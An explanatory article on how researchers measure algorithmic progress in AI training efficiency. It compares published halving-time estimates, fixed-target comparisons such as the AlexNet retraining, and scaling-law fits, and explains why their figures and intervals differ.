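# Uncertainty and bias in estimates of algorithmic progress in AI

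## What is measured and how far the published figures differ

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Computing budgets are growing too, by about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Forecasts of how soon AI will reach some capability depend on both rates, and so does regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that a legal threshold set in training compute has to come down once developers can train dangerous models below it. According to the same paper, published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a 3× to a 60× reduction in compute each year. An older estimate from image recognition is lower, at 1.7×.

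### The saving as a gap between two lines

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, researchers usually approximate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

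On a graph of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, models of several sizes built with an old algorithm form a rising line. Models built with a better algorithm form a line further to the left. If the old algorithm reaches a given score at 10^24 FLOP and the new one reaches it at 2.5 × 10^23, the horizontal gap is a fourfold saving in compute. If the two algorithms came out two years apart, the compute requirement fell by half each year.

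Effective compute is another way to express the same gap. A developer who runs the new algorithm with the full 10^24 FLOP gets the performance that the old algorithm would have needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach. The developer's effective compute is therefore 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. When the gap comes from a single innovation, researchers call the factor, here 4, that innovation's compute-equivalent gain.

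Better training data moves the line in the drawing to the left, just as a better architecture does. Compute totals alone cannot separate the two, so "algorithmic progress" as usually measured includes gains from data. For this reason, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" in a 2026 essay for its *Gradient Updates* newsletter. The lines also need not be parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows, and the saving depends on the reference level, meaning the score (or the older algorithm) used for comparison. Such an innovation is scale-dependent, so an estimate of how much compute it saves applies only to a particular scale.

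### Halving times and annual factors

Some studies report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. It is the same number as the doubling time of effective compute due to algorithms. Others report an annual factor, which is how many times less compute the same performance takes after one year. The conversion is

annual factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

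A halving time of 16 months is equivalent to an annual factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7×. Eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8×, and two months gives 2^6, or 64×. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual factor, so 10× a year is a halving every 3.6 months. Some authors use orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so 10× a year is 1 OOM a year and 2.8× is 0.45.

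These rates differ more than they appear to, because they compound. Over six years, the 16-month rate cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 23 and the 8-month rate by a factor of 512. The two-month rate would cut it by a factor of about 69 billion.

### What goes into an estimate

Ho's essay explains that any estimate drawn from existing models requires each model's training compute, a measure of its performance, and its release date. Developers often do not disclose training compute. Performance is hard to compare because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have no common test. Researchers can avoid relying on other people's records by training old and new designs themselves in controlled experiments, but so far they have done this only with very small models.

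The traditional measure of a language model's performance is loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A perplexity of 20, which corresponds to a loss of about 3.0, means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens.

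A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and its training data. A standard form, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other two terms are the errors that come from a finite model and finite data. The scaling exponents α and β set how fast those errors shrink: with an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many parameters cut the model-size error roughly in half. A better algorithm enters such a formula as though N and D were larger than they really are.

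Most published rates come with a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times, 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true value, provided that the statistical model's assumptions hold. A common way to compute an interval is the bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with some entries repeated and others left out, and fits the model again. After many such draws, the interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 100 draws to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The median was 7.2× and the interval ran from 3.3× to 45.7×. Resampling shows how much a result depends on which models happened to be in the dataset, but it can't detect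 errors shared by all the models in the dataset.

### The main estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020) used a fixed target, measuring how much compute an image classifier needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. They found a 44-fold drop, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reports as efficiency doubling every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Aaron Scher (2025) made fixed-target comparisons for language models. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), fitted a statistical model inspired by scaling laws, and Ho and colleagues (2024) applied that approach to language models.

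Later work changed the measure of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) merged 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and tried several methods on it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained historical designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and in a separate study inferred efficiency from the falling price of running open models.

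In the table, pre-training means the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training means the refinement that follows. Halving times are in brackets after the annual factors. Intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the figure was quoted without an interval.

| Study | Models and period | Stage covered | Method | Central value, per year | Interval, per year |
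|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Training | Fixed target | 1.7× (16 months) | — |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classifiers, about a decade from 2012 | Training | Statistical model | 2.5× (9 months) | 1.4×–8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Statistical model | 2.7× (8.4 months) | 1.8×–6.3×; with updated data 1.5×–64× |
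| Scher (2025) | Language models | Mostly pre-training | Fixed target | Median 16× (3 months); author's own guess 20× | 2×–200× around the guess (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Language models up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Effect of compute taken from three model families | 6× (4.6 months) | 1×–50× across families |
| Same, all models | As above | As above | Effect of compute taken from all models | 2.7× or 3.5×, by definition of the frontier | 1.1×–6.5× or 2.6×–4.8× |
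| Same, least squares | As above | As above | Regression | 20× (2.8 months) | 7×–40× |
| Same, direct comparison | As above | As above | Fixed target | Median 10× (3.6 months) | 2×–400× (range of results) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Language models, 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model of time horizons | 3.5× (6.6 months) | 2×–40× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Small experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× (10.4 months) | — |
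| Gundlach and colleagues, price study (2025) | Open language models | Running a finished model | Prices, net of cheaper hardware | 3.2× (7.1 months) | 1.5×–6.8× (90%) |

The error bars across the pre-training estimates in Ho's essay range from around 1.1× to 300× a year. The compute requirement takes more than seven years to halve at the lowest rate and about six weeks at the highest.

The intervals themselves are unstable. Ho's essay gives the 2024 study an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, but the paper's own interval was equivalent to 1.8× to 6.3×. Ho attributes the difference to updated data. The upper bound deserves little trust, because it rose tenfold while the central estimate stayed the same. The paper had already reported a much wider range when Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of their statistical model that predicted best. The halving time then ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months,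 which is equivalent to 1.6× to 256× a year.

### Why the figures disagree

Published figures differ partly because the studies measure different quantities. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found widely different figures within one dataset of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Techniques shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold over that period, judged by scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The least compute used by any major developer's model to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and the drop was close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The 7.5-fold figure is an average across all developers, while the larger figures track the single model that used the least compute at each date and so include whatever its developer does better than its rivals. The related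 distinction between reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities and reaching new ones matters a good deal for forecasts.

Agreement between studies can be just as misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, examines three figures that seem to confirm one another independently: the 8-month halving time from the 2024 study, a guess of 4× a year (a six-month halving time) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the roughly 3× a year from the price study. The post argues that each has a different explanation, and that the price figure mostly reflects distillation, which means training small models on the output of large ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead treats the similarity of the price and pre-training figures as agreement, and pools them with two more estimates into a rate of about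 2.5× a year. The post's caution seems right, because Tadepalli concedes that pre-training efficiency is not the relevant quantity for the cost of running models, and two rates with different causes can coincide by chance.

Random error also accounts for part of the difference between published figures. The main method in the 2025 benchmark study relies on an estimate of how much capability rises with extra compute when the algorithm stays the same. That estimate comes from three families of Llama models (Meta's open language models), with four models in each. Two of the families imply progress of 4× or 5× a year, and the third implies 20×. The same study's direct comparisons, which use 6 to 12 models each, range from 2× to 400×. More models would narrow both ranges.

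Systematic bias is harder to deal with because it pushes every estimate of a given design in the same direction, and more data does not remove it. The all-models variant in the table is a clear example. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a fit across all of them credits compute with some of the gains from algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025) say they expect this variant to be too low. It also has the narrowest interval in the table, 2.6× to 4.8×, so estimates should not be ranked by the width of their error bars. Ho's essay also reports Parker Whitfill's objection to fitted models that assume all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Laboratories plainly differ in this respect, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated. By Whitfill's argument, the estimate could also be too low.

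### One researcher's best guess

No formula combines these sources of disagreement, so any single figure is a judgement. Ho's is 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×, or a halving time between about two months and a year. The interval expresses his confidence and is not derived from a sampling procedure. He gives no calculation for it and jokes about how arbitrary his answer might be. His estimate covers all training compute, including post-training. None of the estimates he collected fully captures this, because developers publish so little about post-training. This difference may partly explain why his figure is higher than most of the central values in the table, including the main results of the two studies he co-wrote.

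Ho argues for fast progress on the grounds that estimates made in different ways are all consistent with it. He doubts this is a coincidence, though he grants that the methods mostly share similar weaknesses. He also points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute. He calculates that this implies progress of 2× to 5× a year, which supports "several times a year" better than 10×. The biggest problem he raises for his own estimate is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet their algorithms do not look that different. Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent innovations explain much of the gap, but he is not sure that the numbers add up.

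## Comparing models at a fixed performance target

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare the training compute that old and new models need to reach the same score, because this requires no scaling law. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, the slowest rate among the main published estimates.

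### The AlexNet experiment

Hernandez and Brown used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a network has to sort into 1,000 classes. They set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. The open-source copy of AlexNet that they retrained reached this accuracy. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton republished in 2017, reported a top-5 error of 17.0%, or 83.0% accuracy, for the original AlexNet, so "AlexNet level" here is a little below the original. The gap may come from different ways of cropping the test images.

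Besides AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown retrained 14 newer networks, mostly using example code from the PyTorch software library: VGG-11, GoogLeNet, three sizes of ResNet, Wide ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121, SqueezeNet, two MobileNets and three ShuffleNets. They took the figures for a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, from its developers. They calculated the total operations used to train each network by multiplying the operations per training image by the number of images (1.28 million) and by the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, needed to reach the target. The number of images is the same for every network, so the totals differ only because of the operations per image and the number of epochs.

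| Network | Epochs to target | Billion operations per image | Saving against AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7× |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The 44-fold reduction in compute between 2012 and 2019 is the ratio of the first row to the last. It describes only the network that needed the least compute at each date. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed 38% more compute to match AlexNet's accuracy.

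The last row is somewhat suspect because EfficientNet's developers had adjusted that run for fast early learning. They cut the warm-up, an opening phase with small parameter updates, from five epochs to one, which matters because the run takes only four epochs to reach the target. The rate hardly depends on this row, though. If the series stops at ShuffleNet v2 in 2018, the saving is 25-fold in six years, still a halving about every 16 months.

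The halving time was nearly the same for a harder target. EfficientNet-b1 matched ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy with a tenth of the compute, and Hernandez and Brown calculated a halving time of 17 months. The compute needed for other tasks fell much faster. The transformer matched a 2014 translation system three years later with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months. Hernandez and Brown also found an 8-fold reduction in about a year for the board game Go and a 5-fold reduction in two months for the video game Dota 2. Each game comparison covers one research group improving its own system over a short time, and they warn against treating these results as rates for a whole field. They also think the 44× reduction for matching AlexNet understates overall progress, mainly because it leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's performance possible.

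### Tuning the old model and the new one

Before training, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. A model with poorly chosen hyperparameters needs more compute to reach a given score, and may never reach it. Comparisons therefore overstate progress when the old model is poorly tuned and understate it when the new one is.

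Hernandez and Brown did little tuning, mostly keeping PyTorch's suggested settings after trying a few alternatives on one network, ResNet-18. Their one important change was to the learning-rate schedule. Under the suggested schedule, many networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate first dropped by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown therefore made the decline gradual for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. This often raised measured efficiency 2 to 4 times, although final accuracy barely changed. That factor is large relative to the total 44-fold saving. Dividing the total by it leaves an 11- to 22-fold saving and a halving time of roughly 19 to 24 months.

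More tuning of this sort would probably have raised the figure further. The developers of the newer networks had tuned them for final accuracy, which is well above the target, and many of the networks were larger than the target required. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet-level accuracy, it became 2.1 times more efficient. However, AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, so nearly a third of its compute went on the last 0.3 percentage points. If its creators had stopped at epoch 62, the saving would have been only 30-fold, equivalent to a halving about every 17 months.

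An under-tuned baseline can reverse the ranking of two language model designs. Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a 1997 network design that reads text one word at a time, and by 2017 newer designs seemed to have overtaken it. On Penn Treebank, a small standard text dataset, a 24-million-parameter LSTM had a published perplexity (lower is better) of 78.4 in 2014, while a recurrent highway network of the same size, a 2016 design, had 65.4. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned both designs with the same automated hyperparameter search. The LSTM's perplexity fell to 58.3 and the highway network's to 62.2. This 3.9-point gap reversed the earlier ranking and exceeded the 1.0 that they judged statistically robust. Even a 10-million-parameter LSTM, at 59.6, beat the larger highway network. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language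 Models* (2017) independently found that a plain LSTM could beat more complex designs.

Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the inventors of the highway network had tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the old baseline. They call this imbalance nearly unavoidable during development. If so, published comparisons usually overstate progress. Removing the error takes a lot of compute. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 training runs, on a dataset that is tiny by modern standards. The study compares perplexity at equal model size, so it does not provide an estimate of compute savings that could be used to correct published halving times.

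Part of the improvement from 78.4 to 58.3 came from newer techniques rather than better settings. The retuned LSTM used one table of word representations for both input and output, and without this its perplexity rose to 63.2. It also used variational dropout, a way of randomly switching off parts of the network to prevent overfitting, and without that its perplexity rose to 64.5. Researchers published both techniques after 2014. A rerun that includes them credits the old design with newer research, which makes measured progress too small.

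Andrej Karpathy's 2022 rework of a 1989 digit-reading network by Yann LeCun and colleagues is a cleaner example. According to Ho and colleagues, Karpathy kept the network's size but modernised its loss function, its optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) and its regularisation, and the error rate fell by 60%. Mistakes on 2,007 test digits fell from 82 to 32. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* presents this as a gain without additional compute, but Karpathy also lengthened training from 23 passes through the data to 80. All of the gain counts as progress if the baseline is the network with its 1989 training recipe, and none of it does if the baseline is the modernised network, though researchers would call either one "the 1989 network".

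Uneven tuning is still a problem when comparing optimisers. AdamW has long been the dominant optimiser for training language models, and many papers have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times from replacing it. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimisers separately and found that the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a speedup of about 10% at the larger size for one such optimiser, and 20–30% for a newer variant. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings that need tuning before AdamW is a fair baseline. It adds that copying AdamW's settings to a new optimiser can handicap the new one.

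Competitions largely solve the problem of under-tuned new models, because every contestant tunes for the exact target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a language model to a loss below 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to *Aster* (2026), the record has fallen from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, a factor of 28. But the starting time dates from before anyone had competed, so the factor includes gains from tuning as well as from new ideas. It also measures elapsed time, so it includes gains from more efficient code. The latest improvement, of 1.6%, came from an AI system, also called Aster, which rewrote low-level chip code and avoided some unnecessary recomputation.

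### Old designs on modern software

Another objection to retraining old models is that it hides improvements in software. Libraries such as cuDNN and cuBLAS, which carry out a neural network's standard operations on graphics chips, have improved substantially since 2012. A copy of AlexNet retrained years later benefits from these improvements just as a new network does. Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that comparing the two therefore underestimates progress, because it leaves out the gains from software. They excluded such reruns from their dataset partly for this reason.

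The objection has less force than it seems for the AlexNet experiment, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, not hours. A faster library performs the same operations in less time, so the count stays the same. They list better chip code among the gains they leave out. This omission can be very large when measured in time or money. Contestants in DawnBench, a competition in cheap training, cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold drop. The saving in operations at the same target was 10-fold over four years. The drop in cost also includes the effects of better hardware and cheaper cloud computing.

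Modern software does affect the operation count when it changes how a network learns. Hernandez and Brown believe that their copy of AlexNet began training from better initial parameter values than the original did. This would let the copy reach the target in fewer epochs, so the comparison would understate progress. Nobody has measured this effect.

### Sensitivity to the target

The choice of target can affect the estimate more than any of this. In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the halving time for five levels of ImageNet top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's single best guess for each image. The annual factors are calculated from the halving times.

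| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The last figure, 250,000× a year, cannot be a real rate of progress. If a network needed 10^21 operations to reach 88%, a new design two years later would need about 1.6 × 10^10, roughly what EfficientNet-b0 uses to process 40 images once.

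The estimated saving can be absurdly large because an old design may be unable to reach a hard target with any feasible amount of compute. In the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted, predicted accuracy is the product of two fractions, one of which rises with compute and the other with training data. If the data stay the same, the second fraction is a ceiling on accuracy. With the paper's central parameter values, the ceiling for a 2012 algorithm trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images is about 86%. These values imply that the algorithm could reach 60% with roughly AlexNet's compute, but would need about 100,000 times as much to reach 80% and more than 400 million times as much to reach 84%. No amount would get it to 88%, so the saving from any newer algorithm that does reach 88% is infinite. When the target is near the ceiling, the estimate depends more on how near it is than on how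 fast research is moving. Erdil and Besiroglu caution that their formula may fail far outside the observed range, so these multiples only illustrate the mechanism. Even the 88% target is at the edge of the evidence, because recent top networks trained without extra data reached only about 87%.

Erdil and Besiroglu correctly say that the estimate can vary by around a factor of ten, but that range depends entirely on the last row. For targets from 60% to 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4.

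The same rows are evidence against their suggestion that they found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown (a halving time of nine months against 16) partly because AlexNet is an easy target. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and their estimates on either side of that level are 7.7 and 7.5 months. (One passage of the paper gives AlexNet's accuracy as 36.7%, which is its error rate.) Hernandez and Brown's check at ResNet-50 level also showed no speed-up at a harder target. The difference must come mostly from something else, such as the use of published results instead of reruns, or from chance. Chance is enough to explain it, because 16 months falls within the 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, as Epoch AI points out in its summary of the paper.

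Ho and colleagues tried the fixed-target method on language models in an appendix to their 2024 paper. For each of three reference models, they collected models whose loss fell in a band around the reference's level and fitted a straight-line trend to the compute these models used. The halving time for compute was 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's level, 5.9 months at GPT-2's and 6.9 months at Gopher's. These correspond to annual factors of about 1.7×, 4.1× and 3.3×.

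This spread probably comes from the small number of models with known training compute in each band, since a handful of them can change the slope of the trend, rather than from differences in the targets' difficulty. The bands for Megatron-LM (a loss of 2.87 to 3.06) and GPT-2 (2.79 to 2.93) overlap, so the two targets are nearly the same, but the halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. Gopher's band is also wide, running from 1.87 to 2.32. The paper's main statistical model implies that loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, so going from the worst loss in the band to the best takes about 75 times as much compute. The method nevertheless treats all models in the band as equally good. If the later models happened to cluster at the worse end, the trend would show a large drop in compute that didn't come from better algorithms.

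Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, shows a similar spread. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Florian Dorner, which found that the amount of practice such systems need to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the threshold. Ho and colleagues say they did not rely on their own fixed-target figures because the results depended on the reference level and there were too few comparable models. For their main estimate, they fitted a single formula to models of every performance level.

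## Fitting one statistical model to hundreds of published results

Researchers can fit a formula that predicts performance from a model's size, training data and release date, then calculate the rate of progress from the fitted coefficients. This uses far more of the published record than a fixed-target comparison does. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a post on Anson Ho's personal website, describes the method as averaging over performance thresholds to get a single growth rate. According to the post, the method needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

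### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho and colleagues collected published perplexity scores on three standard texts (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank) and had enough information to use 231 language models. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, dropped the constant E, and let both remaining terms shrink over time:

L = A·e^(−rt)/N^α + B·e^(−st)/D^β

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. The new variable t is the number of years since a reference date. The year coefficients r and s set how fast each term shrinks when only the date changes. A and B differ between the three texts, because some texts are harder to predict than others, but the other four coefficients are the same for all of them.

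The halving time comes from rearranging the first term. Since e^(−rt)/N^α equals 1/(N·e^(rt/α))^α, a model with N parameters built t years after the reference date does as well on this term as an older model with N·e^(rt/α) parameters. That multiplier reaches 2 when t = ln 2 × α/r. By the same steps, the effective amount of data doubles every ln 2 × β/s years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute, and

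halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ (r/α + s/β)

The fitted values in the first version of the paper, a preprint from March 2024, were:

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| α, scaling exponent for parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| r, year coefficient for parameters | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| β, scaling exponent for data | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| s, year coefficient for data | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

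With these values, r/α is 0.06 and s/β is 0.90, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is the median over bootstrap resamples, so the two need not match exactly. Nearly all of the progress is in the data term. Effective data doubles every nine months, while effective parameters take almost 12 years to double.

### Why the estimate is fragile

Neither year coefficient differs significantly from zero. Both intervals include negative values, which would mean that newer models use parameters or data less efficiently than older ones. The combined rate is significant only because the errors in r and s offset each other. In resamples where one coefficient is high, the other tends to be low. If the exponents stay at their central values, r = −0.030 and s = 0.056 also give a halving time of 8.7 months, and r = 0.030 and s = 0.021 give 8.6 months.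 These two pairs are barely distinguishable from the data, but the first implies that models get worse at using parameters every year, while the second implies that nearly half of all progress is better use of parameters.

Ho and colleagues write that the overall halving time is always positive. Their plot of 1,000 resamples is a little less reassuring, because r + s is above zero in 95.2% of them. However, the halving time gives more weight to s than this sum does.

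A bigger problem is that training compute doubled about every six months over the period, so a lower loss in a later year could come from more compute or from better algorithms. If every model had used exactly the typical amount of compute for its year, the fit could not separate the two effects, however many models it included. The fit therefore depends on models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date.

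A rough calculation shows how sensitive the estimated halving time is to the scaling exponent. Suppose that, at the fitted exponent, loss falls each year by as much as 3.4 doublings of compute would reduce it. Two of those doublings came from physical compute, which leaves 1.4 for algorithms and gives a halving time of 8.4 months. If the true exponent is 20% lower, each doubling achieves 20% less, so the same fall in loss takes 4.3 doublings. Algorithms then account for 2.3 of them, and the halving time is about five months. If the exponent is 20% higher, the total is 2.9 doublings, algorithms account for 0.9, and the halving time is 14 months. Errors of 20% in either direction are therefore enough to span almost the whole published interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The exponents are less certain than that, since the interval for α alone runs from 0.045 to 0.127. Both are also far below the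 0.3 or so that Hoffmann and colleagues found, which Ho and colleagues tentatively attribute to the range of compute in their data.

The same uncertainty affects the paper's other main result, that scaling up models and datasets produced 60–95% of the improvement in performance and algorithms produced 5–40%. Ho and colleagues calculated these shares from the fitted formula, so a different scaling exponent would change them. They used Shapley values, which average the effect of changing one factor over every order in which the factors could change.

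In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's vision paper, the researchers say they would gain most from models with unusual amounts of compute and data for their year. More data of the kind they already have would not help much. They could train such unusual models themselves, but techniques meant for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale. One participant adds that AI researchers have little reason to make algorithms work well on small budgets, which makes compute and data look more important than they are.

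### The earlier model for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu had run into similar difficulties two years earlier. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* fits a model to 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. The model adds the year to both a compute term and a data term. The halving time is ln 2 times the compute exponent (0.154) divided by the year coefficient for compute (0.159), or eight months. The mean over bootstrap resamples was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

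In the vision model, the year coefficient for compute was significant and the one for data was not. In the statistical model for language, nearly all of the estimated progress was in the use of data. The comparison is inexact because the vision formula has a term for compute where the language formula has one for parameters. Even so, the contrast probably reflects poorly determined coefficients more than a real difference between images and text.

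Fitting such a model means searching for the coefficients that make the observed scores most probable. In the vision data, this search had several local maxima, which are sets of coefficients that fit better than all nearby alternatives. These maxima were far apart and fitted the data about equally well. A different maximum from the usual one gave the best fit in 2% to 5% of resamples, depending on the variant of the model, and this greatly inflated the estimated errors.

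Erdil and Besiroglu solved this by adding priors, which are assumptions about the likely values of the coefficients before seeing the data. They centred the priors on zero and kept them fairly loose so that the data would still determine the result. Without priors, the data coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of resamples. A simpler model would not have needed priors, but they could not find a realistic one in which algorithms could still improve the use of both compute and data.

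Ho and colleagues needed something similar for the language study, so they penalized large coefficients in a way that tends to set weakly supported ones to zero. This may be one reason r is so close to zero.

Both studies also assume a constant rate of progress. The vision model does so as a deliberate compromise, because most of the 124 classifiers date from the later years and a separate efficiency for each year would have been too noisy. Ho and colleagues did test for a single change of pace, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the turning point. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They warn that the test is too weak to rule out smaller changes. So neither study is good evidence on whether algorithmic progress has been speeding up.

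### How the answer depends on the specification

A specification is a choice of formula and of definitions for its inputs. Ho and colleagues published results for many specifications in their preprint and, after correcting their data, in the version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024. The table gives median halving times in months, with intervals in brackets. The intervals are 95% for the preprint and for the four NeurIPS rows that count tokens, and 90% for the other NeurIPS rows.

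| Specification | Preprint, March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several models pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Data counted as tokens seen | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Same, unknown number of epochs set to one | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Tokens seen, with diminishing returns | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
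| Same, unknown number of epochs set to one | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |
| Irreducible loss E added | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Vocabulary size added | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Correlation within papers modelled | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |
| Non-transformers only | 8.8 (−30.6 to 34.8) | no median given (−11.7 to 8.0) |

How training data is counted matters most. The preferred model uses dataset size, but many developers train for several epochs, and some papers report 100 to 1,000. The alternative is to count tokens seen, which is dataset size multiplied by the number of epochs. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law defines data this way, and 6 × N × D measures compute only if D is defined this way. In the preprint, counting tokens seen cuts the halving time from 8.4 to 3.5 months.

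Part of that drop may come from the change of sample, which excludes about 90 models with an unknown number of epochs. When Ho and colleagues kept those models and assumed one epoch for each, the halving time went back up to 9.1 months. But on the corrected data, the same assumption gave 1.7 months, with an interval that includes negative values. Ho and colleagues think that assuming one epoch may be a poor guess. They also object to counting tokens seen at all, because repeated passes through the same data bring diminishing returns. The version that allows for diminishing returns is a reasonable alternative to their preferred model, and it gives shorter halving times unless the missing epochs are filled in.

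Models from the same paper usually share methods, so they are not independent evidence. For the main analysis, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models per paper. As a check, they kept all the models and estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper. This hardly changed the halving time in the preprint, but in the revised version it shortened the halving time to 4.5 months, compared with 6.1 for the preferred model.

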